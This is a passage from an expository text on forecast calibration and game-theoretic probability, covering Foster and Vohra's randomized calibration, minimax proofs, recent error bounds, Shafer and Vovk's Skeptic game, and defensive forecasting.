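With sharp boundaries, every deterministic method fails on some sequence. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) argues that failure is the normal case. Two players build an endless sequence by taking turns to add any finite string of 0s and 1s. The second player can always make a given forecaster fail the test at 1/2. On each turn she adds outcomes that contradict his forecasts until, in one of the test's two groups of days, the average difference between outcome and forecast is at least 1/4 in size. Topologists call a property of sequences typical if the second player can always force it. In this sense every Bayesian typically fails the test, even though he is certain that he will pass.

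This is a weak reason to distrust Bayesians in practice, because by the same standard a typical sequence has no limiting frequency. The second player can prevent one by adding a very long run of 1s on one turn and a longer run of 0s on the next. Frequencies of rain settle down, so the sequences that forecasters meet are not typical in the topological sense.

### Hiding the forecast

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let Forecaster randomize. Each round now goes like this:

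1. Forecaster assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible forecasts and draws one of them at random.
2. Reality chooses the outcome without seeing which forecast he drew.
3. Both players reveal their moves.

Reality may know Forecaster's method and the whole history, and can work out today's probabilities from them. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual model, in which she sees everything Forecaster does except his randomization.

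A single day shows why this matters. For each possible forecast, let the gap be the number of wet days on which Forecaster used it, minus the number he predicted. If he has said 45% on 20 days and 12 were wet, the gap at 0.45 is 12 − 9 = 3. Suppose the gap at 0.55 is −1. He can then draw 0.45 with probability 1/4 and 0.55 with probability 3/4, so that the two gaps, weighted by these probabilities, cancel. The sum of the squared gaps is now 10, and it changes as follows:

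| Forecast drawn | Probability | Change if it rains | Change if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1/4 | +3.60 | −2.50 |
| 0.55 | 3/4 | −0.70 | +1.40 |
| Average | | +0.38 | +0.43 |

Whatever Reality chooses, she adds only about 0.4 on average. If she could see the draw, she would choose rain when the forecast was 0.45 and dry weather when it was 0.55, adding 1.95 on average. If the list of forecasts includes 0 and 1, Forecaster can always find either a gap of 0 or a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts, because the gap is never negative at 0 and never positive at 1.

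The condition that Reality can't see the draw is harmless for rain, but it fails when the announcement affects the outcome. Drivers who hear a warning of a traffic jam respond to the number they hear, and a warning hidden until the evening is useless. Randomizing does not help, since, as Belot notes, Nature can respond to the number that comes out. If the chance of a jam varies continuously with the announced probability, the two must be equal at some value, and Forecaster can announce that value if he knows the relation. Oakes's rule has no such value because it jumps at 1/2.

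### The minimax proof

Hart (2022) recounts in *Calibrated Forecasts* that Foster and Vohra wrote a technical report in 1991 but needed seven years to publish it, because many journals immediately rejected it, saying the result "cannot be true". In 1995 Hart found a short proof using John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem.

The total calibration error is the sum of the sizes of the gaps over all the forecasts used. On the eight days of alternating rain, the constant forecast of 1/2 has a total error of 0. The rule that repeats the last outcome has an error of 8, because it gave 0 on the four wet days and 1 on the four dry ones. The rule that gives 3/4 on odd days and 1/4 on even days has an error of 2.

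Suppose first that Forecaster knows Reality's strategy, including the probabilities with which she randomizes, though not how her coins will land. He can then calculate the probability q of rain each day, given the history. He rounds q to the nearest of m evenly spaced forecasts, which for m = 10 are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. His error has two sources:

- **Rounding.** Each forecast is within 1/(2m) of q, so over T days rounding contributes at most T/(2m).
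- **Chance.** The difference between the outcome and q has an expected value of 0 whatever happened before, and its variance is at most 1/4. Over n days with the same forecast, these differences therefore add up to at most about ½√n on average. The sum over all m forecasts is largest when Forecaster uses each of them T/m times, which gives m × ½√(T/m) = ½√(mT).

The expected total error is therefore at most

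T/(2m) + ½√(mT).

A finer grid reduces the first term but increases the second, since fewer days share each forecast. With m = T^(1/3), both terms equal ½T^(2/3), and the bound is T^(2/3). After 1,000 days with ten possible forecasts, the error is at most 100, or 0.1 a day. The bound falls to 0.01 a day after a million days, or about 2,700 years of daily forecasts.

Forecaster doesn't know Reality's strategy, but the minimax theorem shows that this knowledge isn't needed. The theorem covers games in which each player has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If, for every strategy of Reality, Forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected error at or below a number v, then a single strategy of Forecaster keeps it at or below v against all of them. Hart points out that this looks like a fallacy, since every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of all children.

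A simple guessing game shows how this can be true. Reality hides a coin with heads or tails up, and Forecaster guesses which. If he knows that she chooses heads 60% of the time, he can say heads and be right 60% of the time. Whatever her percentages are, if he knows them, he can be right at least half the time. He can also be right half the time without knowing them, by tossing a fair coin to choose his guess. This guarantee requires randomization, since she can beat either fixed guess by always choosing the other side. It can also fail when the players have infinitely many strategies, as in a game where the player who names the higher whole number wins.

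For a fixed T and a fixed grid, the calibration game is finite. Forecaster therefore has a randomized strategy with an expected total error of at most about T^(2/3) against every Reality, including one who reacts to his past forecasts. This argument does not construct the strategy, and searching for it is infeasible. Even with ten days and ten possible forecasts, a deterministic strategy must choose a forecast for each of 1,023 possible records of past weather, so there are 10¹⁰²³ deterministic strategies to mix. Practical methods use explicit rules, such as randomizing between two neighbouring forecasts.

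### A gambler who chooses only when to bet

Vovk called Foster and Vohra's paper the pioneering work of the Skeptic-based approach. Their theorem involves no betting, but calibration can be described in terms of bets. Suppose that whenever the forecast is 30%, a gambler buys one ticket that costs 0.30 and pays 1 if it rains. His total winnings equal the gap at 0.30. If it rains on 40% of those days, he makes an average of 0.10 a day. If it rains on 20% of them, a gambler who sells the tickets makes the same profit. Forecaster is calibrated when no such gambler, at any forecast, makes a steady profit.

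These gamblers, like von Mises's, choose when to bet but always stake the same amount. Forecaster may have to face many more of them. *Calibration*, a 2011 survey by Foster and Vohra, gives the example of weather that repeats two dry days and two wet ones. A constant forecast of 1/2 matches the frequency of rain overall, on odd days and on even days, but a gambler who bets on rain after every two dry days wins every time. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomizing Forecaster can be calibrated for any countable list of rules for choosing when to bet, including every rule that a computer could carry out.

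Church proposed that list for collectives in 1940, but the theorem uses it in the opposite direction. Wald fixed a probability and constructed outcomes to fit it, whereas Forecaster constructs probabilities to fit whatever outcomes occur. He needs no knowledge of meteorology to do this, so passing the tests is little evidence that he has any.

Ville's objection applies here too, since forecasts can satisfy every selection rule and still lose to a gambler who varies his stakes. Vovk and Shafer criticize the earlier work on calibration for staying "too close to von Mises" and being needlessly complicated as a result. They use the same minimax argument to show that a randomizing Forecaster can almost surely keep any Skeptic from becoming infinitely rich, if Skeptic announces before each forecast how he will bet for each possible forecast. The result covers a Skeptic who bets on violations of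 the law of the iterated logarithm.

### Between √T and T^(2/3)

For two decades nobody knew whether Forecaster could make his calibration error grow more slowly than T^(2/3). The only known lower bound came from the case where Reality tosses a fair coin. If Forecaster always says 1/2, chance alone gives him an expected error of about 0.4√T, or 40 in 10,000 days, and no method can make the error grow more slowly than √T.

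Even a Forecaster who knows the true probability cannot improve on the T^(2/3) bound by announcing it rounded to a grid. As Hart notes, if Reality picks the true probability q uniformly between 0 and 1 each day, Forecaster uses every forecast on the grid equally often, and the error due to chance is as large as the bound allows.

Forecaster can improve his calibration by making bad forecasts that offset old errors. Suppose it has rained three more times than predicted on days when he forecast 70%, and that today's chance of rain, q, is 40%. If he forecasts 70% anyway, the excess falls on average by 0.3, and by 3 over ten such days, which cancels it. In general, he can reduce an excess of wet days at any forecast above q, and a shortfall at any forecast below q, by making that forecast again.

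Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, distilled this into a board game called sign preservation. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, modified its rules so that a cell can be used again after it has been emptied. The board is a row of n empty cells, which stand for narrow ranges of forecasts. One player, Pointer, acts for Reality, and the other, Labeler, acts for Forecaster:

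1. Pointer picks an empty cell, which stands for today's chance of rain.
2. Labeler may erase any plus signs to the right of that cell and any minus signs to its left. A plus sign stands for a positive gap and a minus sign for a negative one.
3. Labeler writes a plus or a minus in the cell.

Pointer wants as many signs as possible to survive. A simple strategy is to start in the middle, then move right after a plus and left after a minus, each time choosing the middle of the remaining cells. Labeler can then never erase a sign, but on a row of 1,023 cells Pointer has no cells left after ten moves. Reality used the same attack against threshold rules.

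Dagan and colleagues proved that if Pointer can make about n^β signs survive in n^α moves, Reality can force a calibration error of about T^((β+1)/(α+2)). If signs could survive in a fixed share of all n cells after n moves, α and β would both be 1 and the exponent would be 2/3, so the classical method would be optimal. If only a few signs survive after a few moves, the exponent is near 1/2, no better than Reality gets by tossing a fair coin. Qiao and Valiant's strategy for Pointer gives 0.528. Dagan and colleagues raised this to 0.54389 with a Reality who ignores the earlier forecasts.

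They also proved that Labeler can always keep the number of surviving signs below n raised to some power less than 1, which gives Forecaster an exponent below 2/3. Labeler plays the two halves of the row separately. If Pointer fills much of the left half and then moves to the right half, Labeler erases every minus sign on the left. Labeler can then write more minus signs on the right and still stay below the bound, and so writes fewer plus signs there.

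Dagan and colleagues did not say how far below 2/3 their exponent was. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtained the first explicit figure in October 2026, using a simpler strategy for Labeler that searches over numerical parameters could optimize. The last column of the table shows how many times larger each bound becomes when the number of rounds grows a thousandfold:

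| Source | Kind of bound | Exponent of T | Growth over 1,000 times as many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | Lower | 0.5 | 32 |
| Qiao and Valiant | Lower | 0.528 | 38 |
| Dagan and colleagues | Lower | 0.54389 | 43 |
| Dai and Fishelson | Upper | 0.66294 | 97 |
| Foster and Vohra | Upper | 0.66667 | 100 |

The improvement on the 1998 bound is therefore tiny in practice, and the gap between 0.544 and 0.663 remains wide. These proofs also use the minimax theorem, so they do not provide a usable forecasting method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a method that runs in polynomial time, but its exponent is also unspecified.

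Regret against a finite pool of experts grows like √T, and the lower bound of T^0.54389 proves that calibration error cannot match this rate. With 10,000 rounds, exponential weights guarantees a regret of at most 0.019 a round against 1,000 experts, while Hart's argument guarantees a calibration error of about 0.046 a round. The two numbers measure different things. Regret compares total losses, so good and bad rounds offset each other, whereas calibration error sums the absolute gaps across all the forecasts, so positive and negative gaps do not cancel.

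The faster rate is possible again if Forecaster only has to be calibrated up to a fixed tolerance. If he always chooses from the same ten forecasts and accepts a rounding error of 0.05 a day, the rest of his error is at most ½√(10/T) a day. Gupta and Ramdas prove that 1/√T is the best possible rate in general for this kind of calibration. For smooth calibration, in which the tests cannot have sharp boundaries, Ji and Gu prove that the best total error is of order √T, whether or not Reality reacts to past forecasts.

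Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of several groups of rounds as well as overall. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that three groups are enough to force an error of order T^(2/3) if group membership may depend on the forecast. Multicalibration is therefore strictly harder than plain calibration, whose error exponent is below 2/3.

Forecasters who only want a small loss can use a weaker condition than calibration. In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, Noarov and Roth (2026) aim to match the squared loss of combinations of simple rules, with an excess per round that shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds. Calibration is unattainable at that rate, so they replace it with a condition they call self-orthogonality. It requires only that the sum of (2p − 1)(y − p) over all rounds stay small, where p is the forecast and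 y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose it rains on 85 of 100 days with a 90% forecast and on 80 of 100 days with a 70% forecast. The gaps between the actual and expected numbers of rainy days are −5 and +10, so the calibration error is 15. Self-orthogonality weights these gaps by 0.8 and 0.4, which gives −4 and +4, so they cancel.

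## Skeptic as a player, 1984 to 2019

Anyone can check calibration from a list of forecasts and outcomes, without knowing how Forecaster chose his numbers. Many standard statistical tests also require knowing what he would have forecast if the outcomes had been different. In 1984 Dawid proposed avoiding such tests. Over the next 35 years, his proposal grew into a version of probability theory in which a gambler, Skeptic, replaces an assumed distribution.

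### The prequential principle

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, introduced the approach as "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Its main principle, which he states in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, is to judge a forecasting system only by the forecasts it delivered and the outcomes that followed. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), he recalls seeing no point in estimating an unknown mean if nobody will ever find out whether the estimate was right, a problem that forecasts of observable things don't have.

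In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk (1999) give an example of a test that breaks the principle. Here is a version with temperatures. Ann and Ben forecast how many degrees each day will be above normal. They make the same forecast for day 1. After that, Ann expects half of the previous day's figure and Ben always expects 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the figure is 4 every day, their forecasts are identical throughout.

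Suppose someone tests them by calculating the probability that each forecaster's full model gave, before the first day, to a figure of 4 or more on day 10. This probability is 0.00027 under Ann's model, in which temperatures tend to stay near normal, and 0.023 under Ben's. At the 1% level, Ann fails and Ben passes, even though they gave the same forecast as each other every day.

Dawid and Vovk also proposed a stronger principle, that the significance level of a test should not depend on the parts of Forecaster's model that were never used, at least in long runs. They found that many classical tests satisfy this principle, including calibration and the law of the iterated logarithm. To explain why, they described forecasting as a game with a third player, Statistician.

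### The rules of the game

The third player became Skeptic in Shafer and Vovk's 2001 book *Probability and Finance*. He starts with a capital of 1, and each round goes like this:

1. Forecaster announces a probability p.
2. Skeptic announces a number s of tickets to buy at price p. If s is negative, he sells tickets.
3. Reality announces the outcome y, which is 0 or 1.
4. Each ticket pays y, so Skeptic's capital changes by s(y − p).

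Skeptic must choose the number of tickets, s, so that his capital can't go below 0 whichever outcome Reality picks. With a capital of 1 and a forecast of 0.3, he can buy at most 3.33 tickets, since he loses 0.3 on each if it stays dry. He can sell at most 1.43, since he loses 0.7 on each if it rains. He may also sit out any round or stop for good. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) uses the term "optional continuation" for his freedom to go on betting as long as Forecaster keeps forecasting.

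The formula for the capital is Ville's, but his prices came from a distribution P, which fixes a price after every possible history. For ten days of rain or dry weather, that means 1,023 prices, of which the gambler sees only ten. In the new game, Forecaster announces those ten and never has to say what the others would have been. He may use a new satellite image, adopt a new theory or change his mind. Kadane's objection that nobody could write down a full distribution therefore doesn't apply to him.

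Ville's game is the special case in which Forecaster follows some P. A strategy for Skeptic that works against every Forecaster therefore also works against one who follows P, whatever P is. This explains why so many tests satisfy the stronger principle.

The change also helps where a theory gives probabilities for only some of the events involved. Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla (2009), in *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games*, mention genetics, which gives probabilities for the next child's genes once we know the parents, but not for who the next parents will be. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for the result of a measurement, but not for which measurement the physicist will choose. In the game, Reality reveals the parents or the choice of measurement before Forecaster moves, so nobody has to give them a probability.

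### A betting proof of the law of large numbers

The law of large numbers here concerns bias, the average of y − p over all rounds. If it rains on 55% of days and the average forecast is 50%, the bias is 0.05. Shafer and Vovk (2001) prove that Skeptic can get rich if the bias does not shrink to 0, in the chapter of their book titled *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*.

To exploit a positive bias, Skeptic picks a small ε, at most 1/2, and in each round buys ε tickets for every unit of his capital. He risks at most a fraction ε of his capital each round, so he can't go broke. Each round multiplies his capital by 1 + ε(y − p), and after N rounds his capital K is the product of these factors.

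For any t of at least −1/2, ln(1 + t) is at least t − t². Setting t = ε(y − p) and using the fact that (y − p)² is at most 1, we can add up the logarithms to get

ln K ≥ N(ε × bias − ε²).

So if the bias is greater than (ln C)/(εN) + ε, Skeptic ends with more than C. For 10,000 rounds and C = 20, this threshold is lowest when ε is √(ln 20 / 10,000), or about 0.0173. The threshold is then 2ε, or about 0.035. If it rains more often than forecast by a margin above 0.035, Skeptic multiplies his capital by more than 20, no matter how Forecaster chose his probabilities or Reality chose the weather.

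Suppose Forecaster always says 1/2. The result depends on the number of wet days:

| Wet days in 10,000 | Bias | Skeptic's final capital |
|---|---|---|
| 5,350 | +0.035 | about 290 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4,650 | −0.035 | 0.0016 |

The capital of 290 is far above the guaranteed 20 because the proof uses only the bound (y − p)² ≤ 1, and here (y − p)² is always 1/4. More elaborate stakes based on Hoeffding's inequality lower the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.012.

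The last row shows that Skeptic needs a second account that sells tickets. If he puts half his capital in each account, one of them has to multiply its money by 40 to bring his total to 20 times his starting capital. The threshold then rises to about 0.038, but it applies in both directions.

In an endless game, Skeptic divides his capital among infinitely many pairs of accounts, with ε = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If the bias does not converge to 0, then for some ε on this list it is infinitely often above 2ε or below −2ε. At each such round N, the logarithm of the capital in the matching account is at least Nε² plus a constant, so that account grows without limit.

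An account could still lose its winnings between peaks. To prevent this, Skeptic splits each account into parts with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and stops betting with them when their money has multiplied by 2, 4, 8 and so on, respectively. Each stopped part then holds at least as much as the whole account started with, so if infinitely many parts stop, his capital tends to infinity.

Unlike Kolmogorov's law of large numbers, the game version covers every sequence. For each one, either the bias tends to 0 or Skeptic becomes infinitely rich. The proof doesn't assume that the days are independent or that any distribution exists.

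An unbiased forecaster can still forecast badly. The rule that repeats the last outcome has almost no bias, even when wet and dry days alternate and every forecast is wrong. But its forecasts are always probabilities of 0 or 1. When it gives rain a probability of 0, Skeptic can buy any number of tickets on rain for nothing, so he can win any amount if it rains.

### Averaging strategies into one test

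Skeptic can test for several faults at once by dividing his capital among different strategies. His total capital is then the weighted average of what he would have had by using each strategy alone, and it can't go below 0 if it couldn't under any of them. On the eight alternating days with a constant forecast of 1/2, the gambler who bets by the date ends with 256, and Ville's strategy for exploiting frequencies different from 1/2 ends with 0.41. A Skeptic who gives half his capital to each ends with about 128.

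If Skeptic splits the starting capital equally among M strategies, the final capital is at least 1/M of what the best strategy would have produced from the full amount. The same arithmetic limits the regret of a Bayesian mixture of N experts to ln N under logarithmic loss.

In principle, one average could cover every test that can be written down, because there are only countably many, as with Wald's selection rules. Vovk and Shafer warn against making too much of this. If the strategies get shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the 20th starts with about a millionth of the capital. It would have to multiply its money by about 21 million to raise the total to 20 times the starting capital on its own. A practical test averages a short list of strategies aimed at the faults that matter most.

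### Upper probability

Skeptic's strategies can also define probabilities. The upper probability of an event is the smallest starting capital from which he can be sure to end with at least 1 if the event happens, without ever risking debt. If there is no smallest amount, the upper probability is the greatest lower bound of the amounts that suffice. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability that the event doesn't happen.

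Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla trace this idea to Blaise Pascal in 1654. Peter and Paul play fair rounds for 64 pistoles, and Peter needs one more win while Paul needs two. Pascal reasoned backwards. If Paul wins the next round, he will have an even chance of 64, which is worth 32. Before that round, he has an even chance of 32, which is worth 16. Someone with 16 pistoles could bet them all on Paul in two successive rounds and end up with 64 if and only if Paul wins the prize. Paul's probability of winning is therefore 16/64, or 1/4, the price of the prize as a share of its value.

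In the game with a free Forecaster, some events have no useful probability in advance. Before Forecaster speaks, the upper probability of rain tomorrow is 1 and the lower probability is 0, since he might announce anything. Once he says 0.3, both are 0.3, because that is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Other events have a small upper probability before anyone has moved. One is the event that, over the next 10,000 days, the frequency of rain exceeds the average forecast by more than 0.035. Its upper probability is below 1/20, because Skeptic can start with 1/20 and multiply it by more than 20 if the event happens.

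If Forecaster has committed himself to a distribution P, the upper and lower probabilities agree with P on every event it covers. For a Forecaster who has made no such commitment, *Prequential probability* (2009), which shares its main title with Dawid and Vovk's earlier paper, compares game-theoretic probability with its measure-theoretic counterpart, the probability that holds whatever strategy Forecaster uses. For yes-or-no outcomes, an event has game-theoretic probability zero exactly when it has measure-theoretic probability zero.

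### Who can win, and what remains assumed

The theorems above are about what Skeptic can force. Vovk and Shafer also prove two results about what Reality can do if she sees the bets before choosing the outcome.

Reality can keep Skeptic poor on her own. She makes the day dry whenever he has bought tickets and wet whenever he has sold them or done nothing, so he never gains in any round. But if he plays the strategy for the law of large numbers, keeping him poor also makes Forecaster look unbiased.

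Reality and Skeptic together can double Skeptic's capital in every round. If the forecast p is below 0.5, Skeptic buys K/(1 − p) tickets, where K is his capital, and Reality makes it rain. Otherwise he sells K/p tickets and she keeps it dry. With a capital of 1 and a forecast of 0.3, he buys 1.43 tickets for 0.43 and they pay 1.43, so he has 2. After ten rounds he has 1,024. Reality can't do this alone, because Skeptic may refuse to bet.

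Reality could let Skeptic win or lose, so predicting that he will lose is a claim about the world. Vovk and Shafer call this prediction the hypothesis of the excluded gambling system. Under this hypothesis, Reality will move so that Skeptic does not become infinitely rich, however he plays. This is the betting form of Cournot's principle for an endless game. It is not an axiom, and no proof uses it.

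The theorems therefore assume only the rules of the game and nothing about Reality. Skeptic must see the forecast before he bets, he must be able to buy or sell any amount at the forecast price, and each bet must be settled before the next. If he can buy but not sell, for example, he can profit from forecasts that are too low but not from those that are too high.

To apply the theorems, we also need the hypothesis that Skeptic will not get rich. Without it, we know only that either the bias over 10,000 days will be at most 0.035 or one particular strategy will multiply its money by more than 20. If we adopt it, we can predict that the bias will be at most 0.035. If Skeptic gets rich anyway, we drop the hypothesis and conclude that the forecasts were bad.

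The Reality-based approach also relies on Cournot's principle, but it needs an assumption about how Reality produces the data as well.

How plausible the hypothesis is depends on who sets the prices and what Skeptic knows. It is easy to accept for the probabilities of quantum mechanics, which have survived extensive testing. A weather forecaster might claim only that nobody can beat his odds using the public data he works from. Shafer and Vovk (2002), in *On a Review by V. N. Tutubalin*, suggest testing such a forecaster only with strategies that use the same data.

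### Markets

In a financial market, an investor plays Skeptic. The market plays Forecaster when it sets today's price and Reality when it sets tomorrow's. An investor who multiplies his money many times without risking bankruptcy casts doubt on the market's efficiency. Shafer uses this idea to explain why a share's price typically changes about 16 times as much in a year as in a day, 16 being roughly the square root of the 252 trading days in a year. The usual explanation assumes that daily changes are random and uncorrelated, but Shafer's does not.

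The betting explanation assumes neither. Suppose an investor knows that the squares of the daily changes will add up to at most E. He starts with 1 and each day holds 2(y − y₀)/E shares, where y is the latest price and y₀ the price at the start. Because the cross terms in the square of a sum match his daily gains, his capital is always

1 + ((y − y₀)² − sum of squared changes so far)/E.

The sum never exceeds E, so his capital is at least (y − y₀)²/E and never goes below 0. If the price moves by 1 on each of the year's 252 trading days, E is 252. If the price is ever 50 away from its start, the investor can sell out with at least 2,500/252, or nearly 10 times his money. An investor who does the opposite makes about as much if the price never moves more than 5 from its start. So the price should get roughly 16 away from its start during the year, unless someone can get rich this way. Both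 investors need to know the limits in advance. If the limits turn out to be wrong, the investors can still avoid bankruptcy, but the profit is no longer guaranteed.

Shafer and Vovk (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance*, extended the theory after fifteen more years of research. According to *Q&A for Glenn Shafer* (2019), the 2001 book worked through concrete examples, while the new one adds a general abstract theory and treats prices that move in continuous time in a completely different way. Research before the 2019 book had already proved a result about such prices without assuming randomness. If a price moves continuously and doesn't stay constant, its path must be as jagged as Brownian motion, the standard model of random movement, or else a trader can become infinitely rich.

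### Objections from probabilists

Valery Tutubalin, a probabilist at Moscow University, praised the 2001 book in a review. He thought the betting picture was perfect for finance, where money really changes hands, but doubted that one conception of probability could serve every application. Shafer and Vovk quote his objections and reply to them.

Tutubalin objected that nothing guarantees that a weather forecaster's errors are independent, and he recommended checking each day of the week separately. Shafer and Vovk reply that they never assumed independence and that they recommend such checks too, since Skeptic may bet only on Mondays.

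Checking each day of the week separately makes Skeptic less sensitive to an overall bias. Suppose he opens 16 equal accounts, one buying and one selling on all days, and another such pair for each day of the week. A single account then has to multiply its money by 320 to bring his total to 20 times his starting capital. Over 10,000 days, he can detect an overall bias as small as 0.048, compared with 0.038 for two accounts, and a bias of about 0.13 on any one day of the week.

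Tutubalin also asked who could bet on errors of measurement. If astronomers average many measurements of the distance to the sun, nobody can settle a bet on the error of any one of them, because nobody knows the true distance. Shafer and Vovk answer that Skeptic is imaginary and may know things that we don't. If someone who knew the distance couldn't get rich by betting on the errors at a price of 0, the errors must average out. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the hypothesis that Skeptic won't get rich. When he bets against a weather forecaster, we can calculate his capital and give up the hypothesis if he gets rich. We can't calculate his capital when he bets on the errors of measurement, so in that case the hypothesis is as untestable as the usual assumption that the errors are unbiased.

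A more general objection is that the game only restates known theorems in another language. Dawid and Vovk concede some truth in this. For yes-or-no outcomes, the two theories agree on which events have probability zero. This supports the objection, since neither theory rules out anything in the long run that the other allows.

The game has a clearer advantage when outcomes can take many values. The law of large numbers applies even to a Forecaster who announces only an expected temperature each day, without giving a distribution for the temperature. A measure theorist can get the same result by considering every distribution with those expected values. Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla show that the two calculations agree in finite games, where the upper price of a payoff equals its largest expected value over all distributions that fit the forecasts. They find it awkward, though, to say that the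 choices of parents or physicists follow some completely unknown distribution. They also accept that some subjects, such as ergodic theory, belong to measure theory and gain little from betting.

When Shafer recommended Dawid's 1984 paper to colleagues, some doubted that it could be fundamental, because most of statistics analyses data in batches. Dawid answers that treating data as a bag of exchangeable items is a severe limitation, though he thinks about 97% of statistics and machine learning still does it. He also thinks hardly anyone besides Vovk and Shafer has taken the prequential principle seriously.

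Dawid also points out that his approach works well only for forecasts one step ahead. If Forecaster predicts the weather a week ahead every day, he has made six more forecasts before the first bet is settled, and one unexpected storm can spoil several of them together. Skeptic can avoid this by playing seven separate games, each with one forecast a week, but each game then has only a seventh of the data.

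## Defensive forecasting, 1976 to 2026

Forecaster can use a strategy that makes Skeptic rich when forecasts are bad to choose his own forecasts. In 2004, prompted by Shafer's talk at the University of Tokyo, the statistician Akimichi Takemura pointed out that if Forecaster knows how Skeptic will bet, he can choose a forecast at which the bet earns nothing. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer built a forecasting method on this idea and called it defensive forecasting.

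### Takemura's theorem

The rules are those of Skeptic's game, except that Skeptic now commits himself before Forecaster moves. Each round goes like this:

1. Reality announces the data x.
2. Skeptic announces a function S, where S(p) is the number of tickets he will buy if the forecast is p. A negative number means that he sells.
3. Forecaster announces p.
4. Reality announces the outcome y, and Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p).

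The function S must be continuous, so a small change in the forecast changes the bet only slightly. Under these rules Forecaster can ensure that Skeptic's capital never rises, whatever Reality does.

The proof has three cases. If S(p) = 0 for some p, Forecaster announces that p, and Skeptic places no bet. Otherwise S is positive everywhere or negative everywhere, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through 0. If S is positive, Forecaster announces 1, and Skeptic can't gain because he buys tickets that cost 1 and pay at most 1. If S is negative, Forecaster announces 0, and Skeptic can't gain because he sells tickets at a price of 0 and may have to pay out 1 on each.

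For example, a Skeptic who thinks the chance of rain is 70% might buy 10 × (0.7 − p) tickets, where p is Forecaster's probability. Forecaster then announces p = 0.7, so Skeptic buys no tickets. The proof doesn't use the ban on debt, so the result holds even if Skeptic may borrow.

Skeptic can profit from an opponent who always contradicts the forecast by switching from buying to selling at 0.5. Continuity excludes this strategy because the bet jumps at that point. If Skeptic instead moves gradually from buying to selling between 0.49 and 0.51, his bet is 0 at 0.5, so Forecaster announces 0.5.

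Forecaster can defend against many tests at once, because a Skeptic who divides his capital among several continuous strategies still bets continuously. Vovk and colleagues note that the strategies in Shafer and Vovk's 2001 book are all continuous, and they conjecture that every natural law of classical probability leads to a continuous strategy. If so, any such law can be used to make forecasts that obey it.

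### Levin's neutral measure

Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, traces the idea to Leonid Levin, a member of Kolmogorov's school. In 1976 Levin proved the existence of a probability distribution that no outcome can discredit under a given test, which he called a neutral measure. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster rediscovered the use of continuity in 2004, a little before Takemura. They showed that a deterministic Forecaster can be calibrated if the tests change continuously with the forecast.

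Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, retells Levin's proof, which works for any number of outcomes. With two outcomes, let W be the set of forecasts at which Skeptic doesn't gain if the day is wet, and D the set at which he doesn't gain if it is dry. A bet at fair odds has an average gain of 0 under p, so Skeptic can't gain in both cases, and every p belongs to W or D. The forecast 1 belongs to W and the forecast 0 to D. Because S is continuous, each set contains its boundary points. Two such sets cannot cover the whole interval from 0 to 1 without overlapping, and at any forecast in the overlap Skeptic gains nothing whether the day is wet or dry.

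With three outcomes, such as dry, rain and snow, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and each corner is the forecast that one outcome is certain. Each outcome has its own set of forecasts, and a 1929 theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz shows that some forecast belongs to all three sets.

Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, extend the method to let Forecaster announce an expected temperature, either alone or with a figure for how far off he expects to be. If the temperature has to lie between −20 and 40 degrees, he must keep his forecast in that range, since a forecast of 45 would let Skeptic make as much money as he likes by selling. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem instead of the elementary argument about signs.

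### A weak test gives poor forecasts

Takemura's theorem is only as useful as the test that Forecaster defends against. In the proof of the law of large numbers, Skeptic buys tickets on rain in fixed proportion to his capital, whatever the forecast. Because he always bets on rain, Forecaster defends by announcing a probability of 1 every day. These forecasts pass the test because it cannot rain more often than forecast, even though they may be far too high.

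If Skeptic also has an account that sells tickets, the test covers errors in both directions. When the stakes are very small, his net bet has the same sign as the total error so far, which is the number of wet days minus the sum of the forecasts. Forecaster therefore announces 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative. Suppose that he also announces 0 when the total is 0. His forecast for day 1 is then 0, so the total after day 1 equals that day's outcome, which is 1 if wet and 0 if dry. He announces the same number on day 2, so the total after day 2 equals the outcome of day 2. This pattern continues, and every forecast after the first is the previous day's outcome.

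Perdomo and Recht use this derivation to introduce the subject. They point out that the rule appears to rest on a belief that tomorrow will resemble today, but it comes entirely from correcting the last error. When rainy and dry days alternate, the rule is wrong every day, as the table at the start showed.

However, it does very well on the test. In Vovk's version the first forecast is 1/2, and the total error is exactly 1/2 in size after every round, whereas a Forecaster who knows that a coin is fair and always forecasts 1/2 expects a total error of about 40 after 10,000 tosses. Vovk remarks that Forecaster "performs his task too well". The forecasts are sensible only if Skeptic's bet depends on both the forecast and the data.

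### The K29 algorithm

Vovk and colleagues start from a Skeptic who checks calibration. For each level between 0 and 1, he opens one account to buy tickets and one to sell them. His stakes in both are largest when the forecast is at that level and fall off on either side along a bell curve of width σ.

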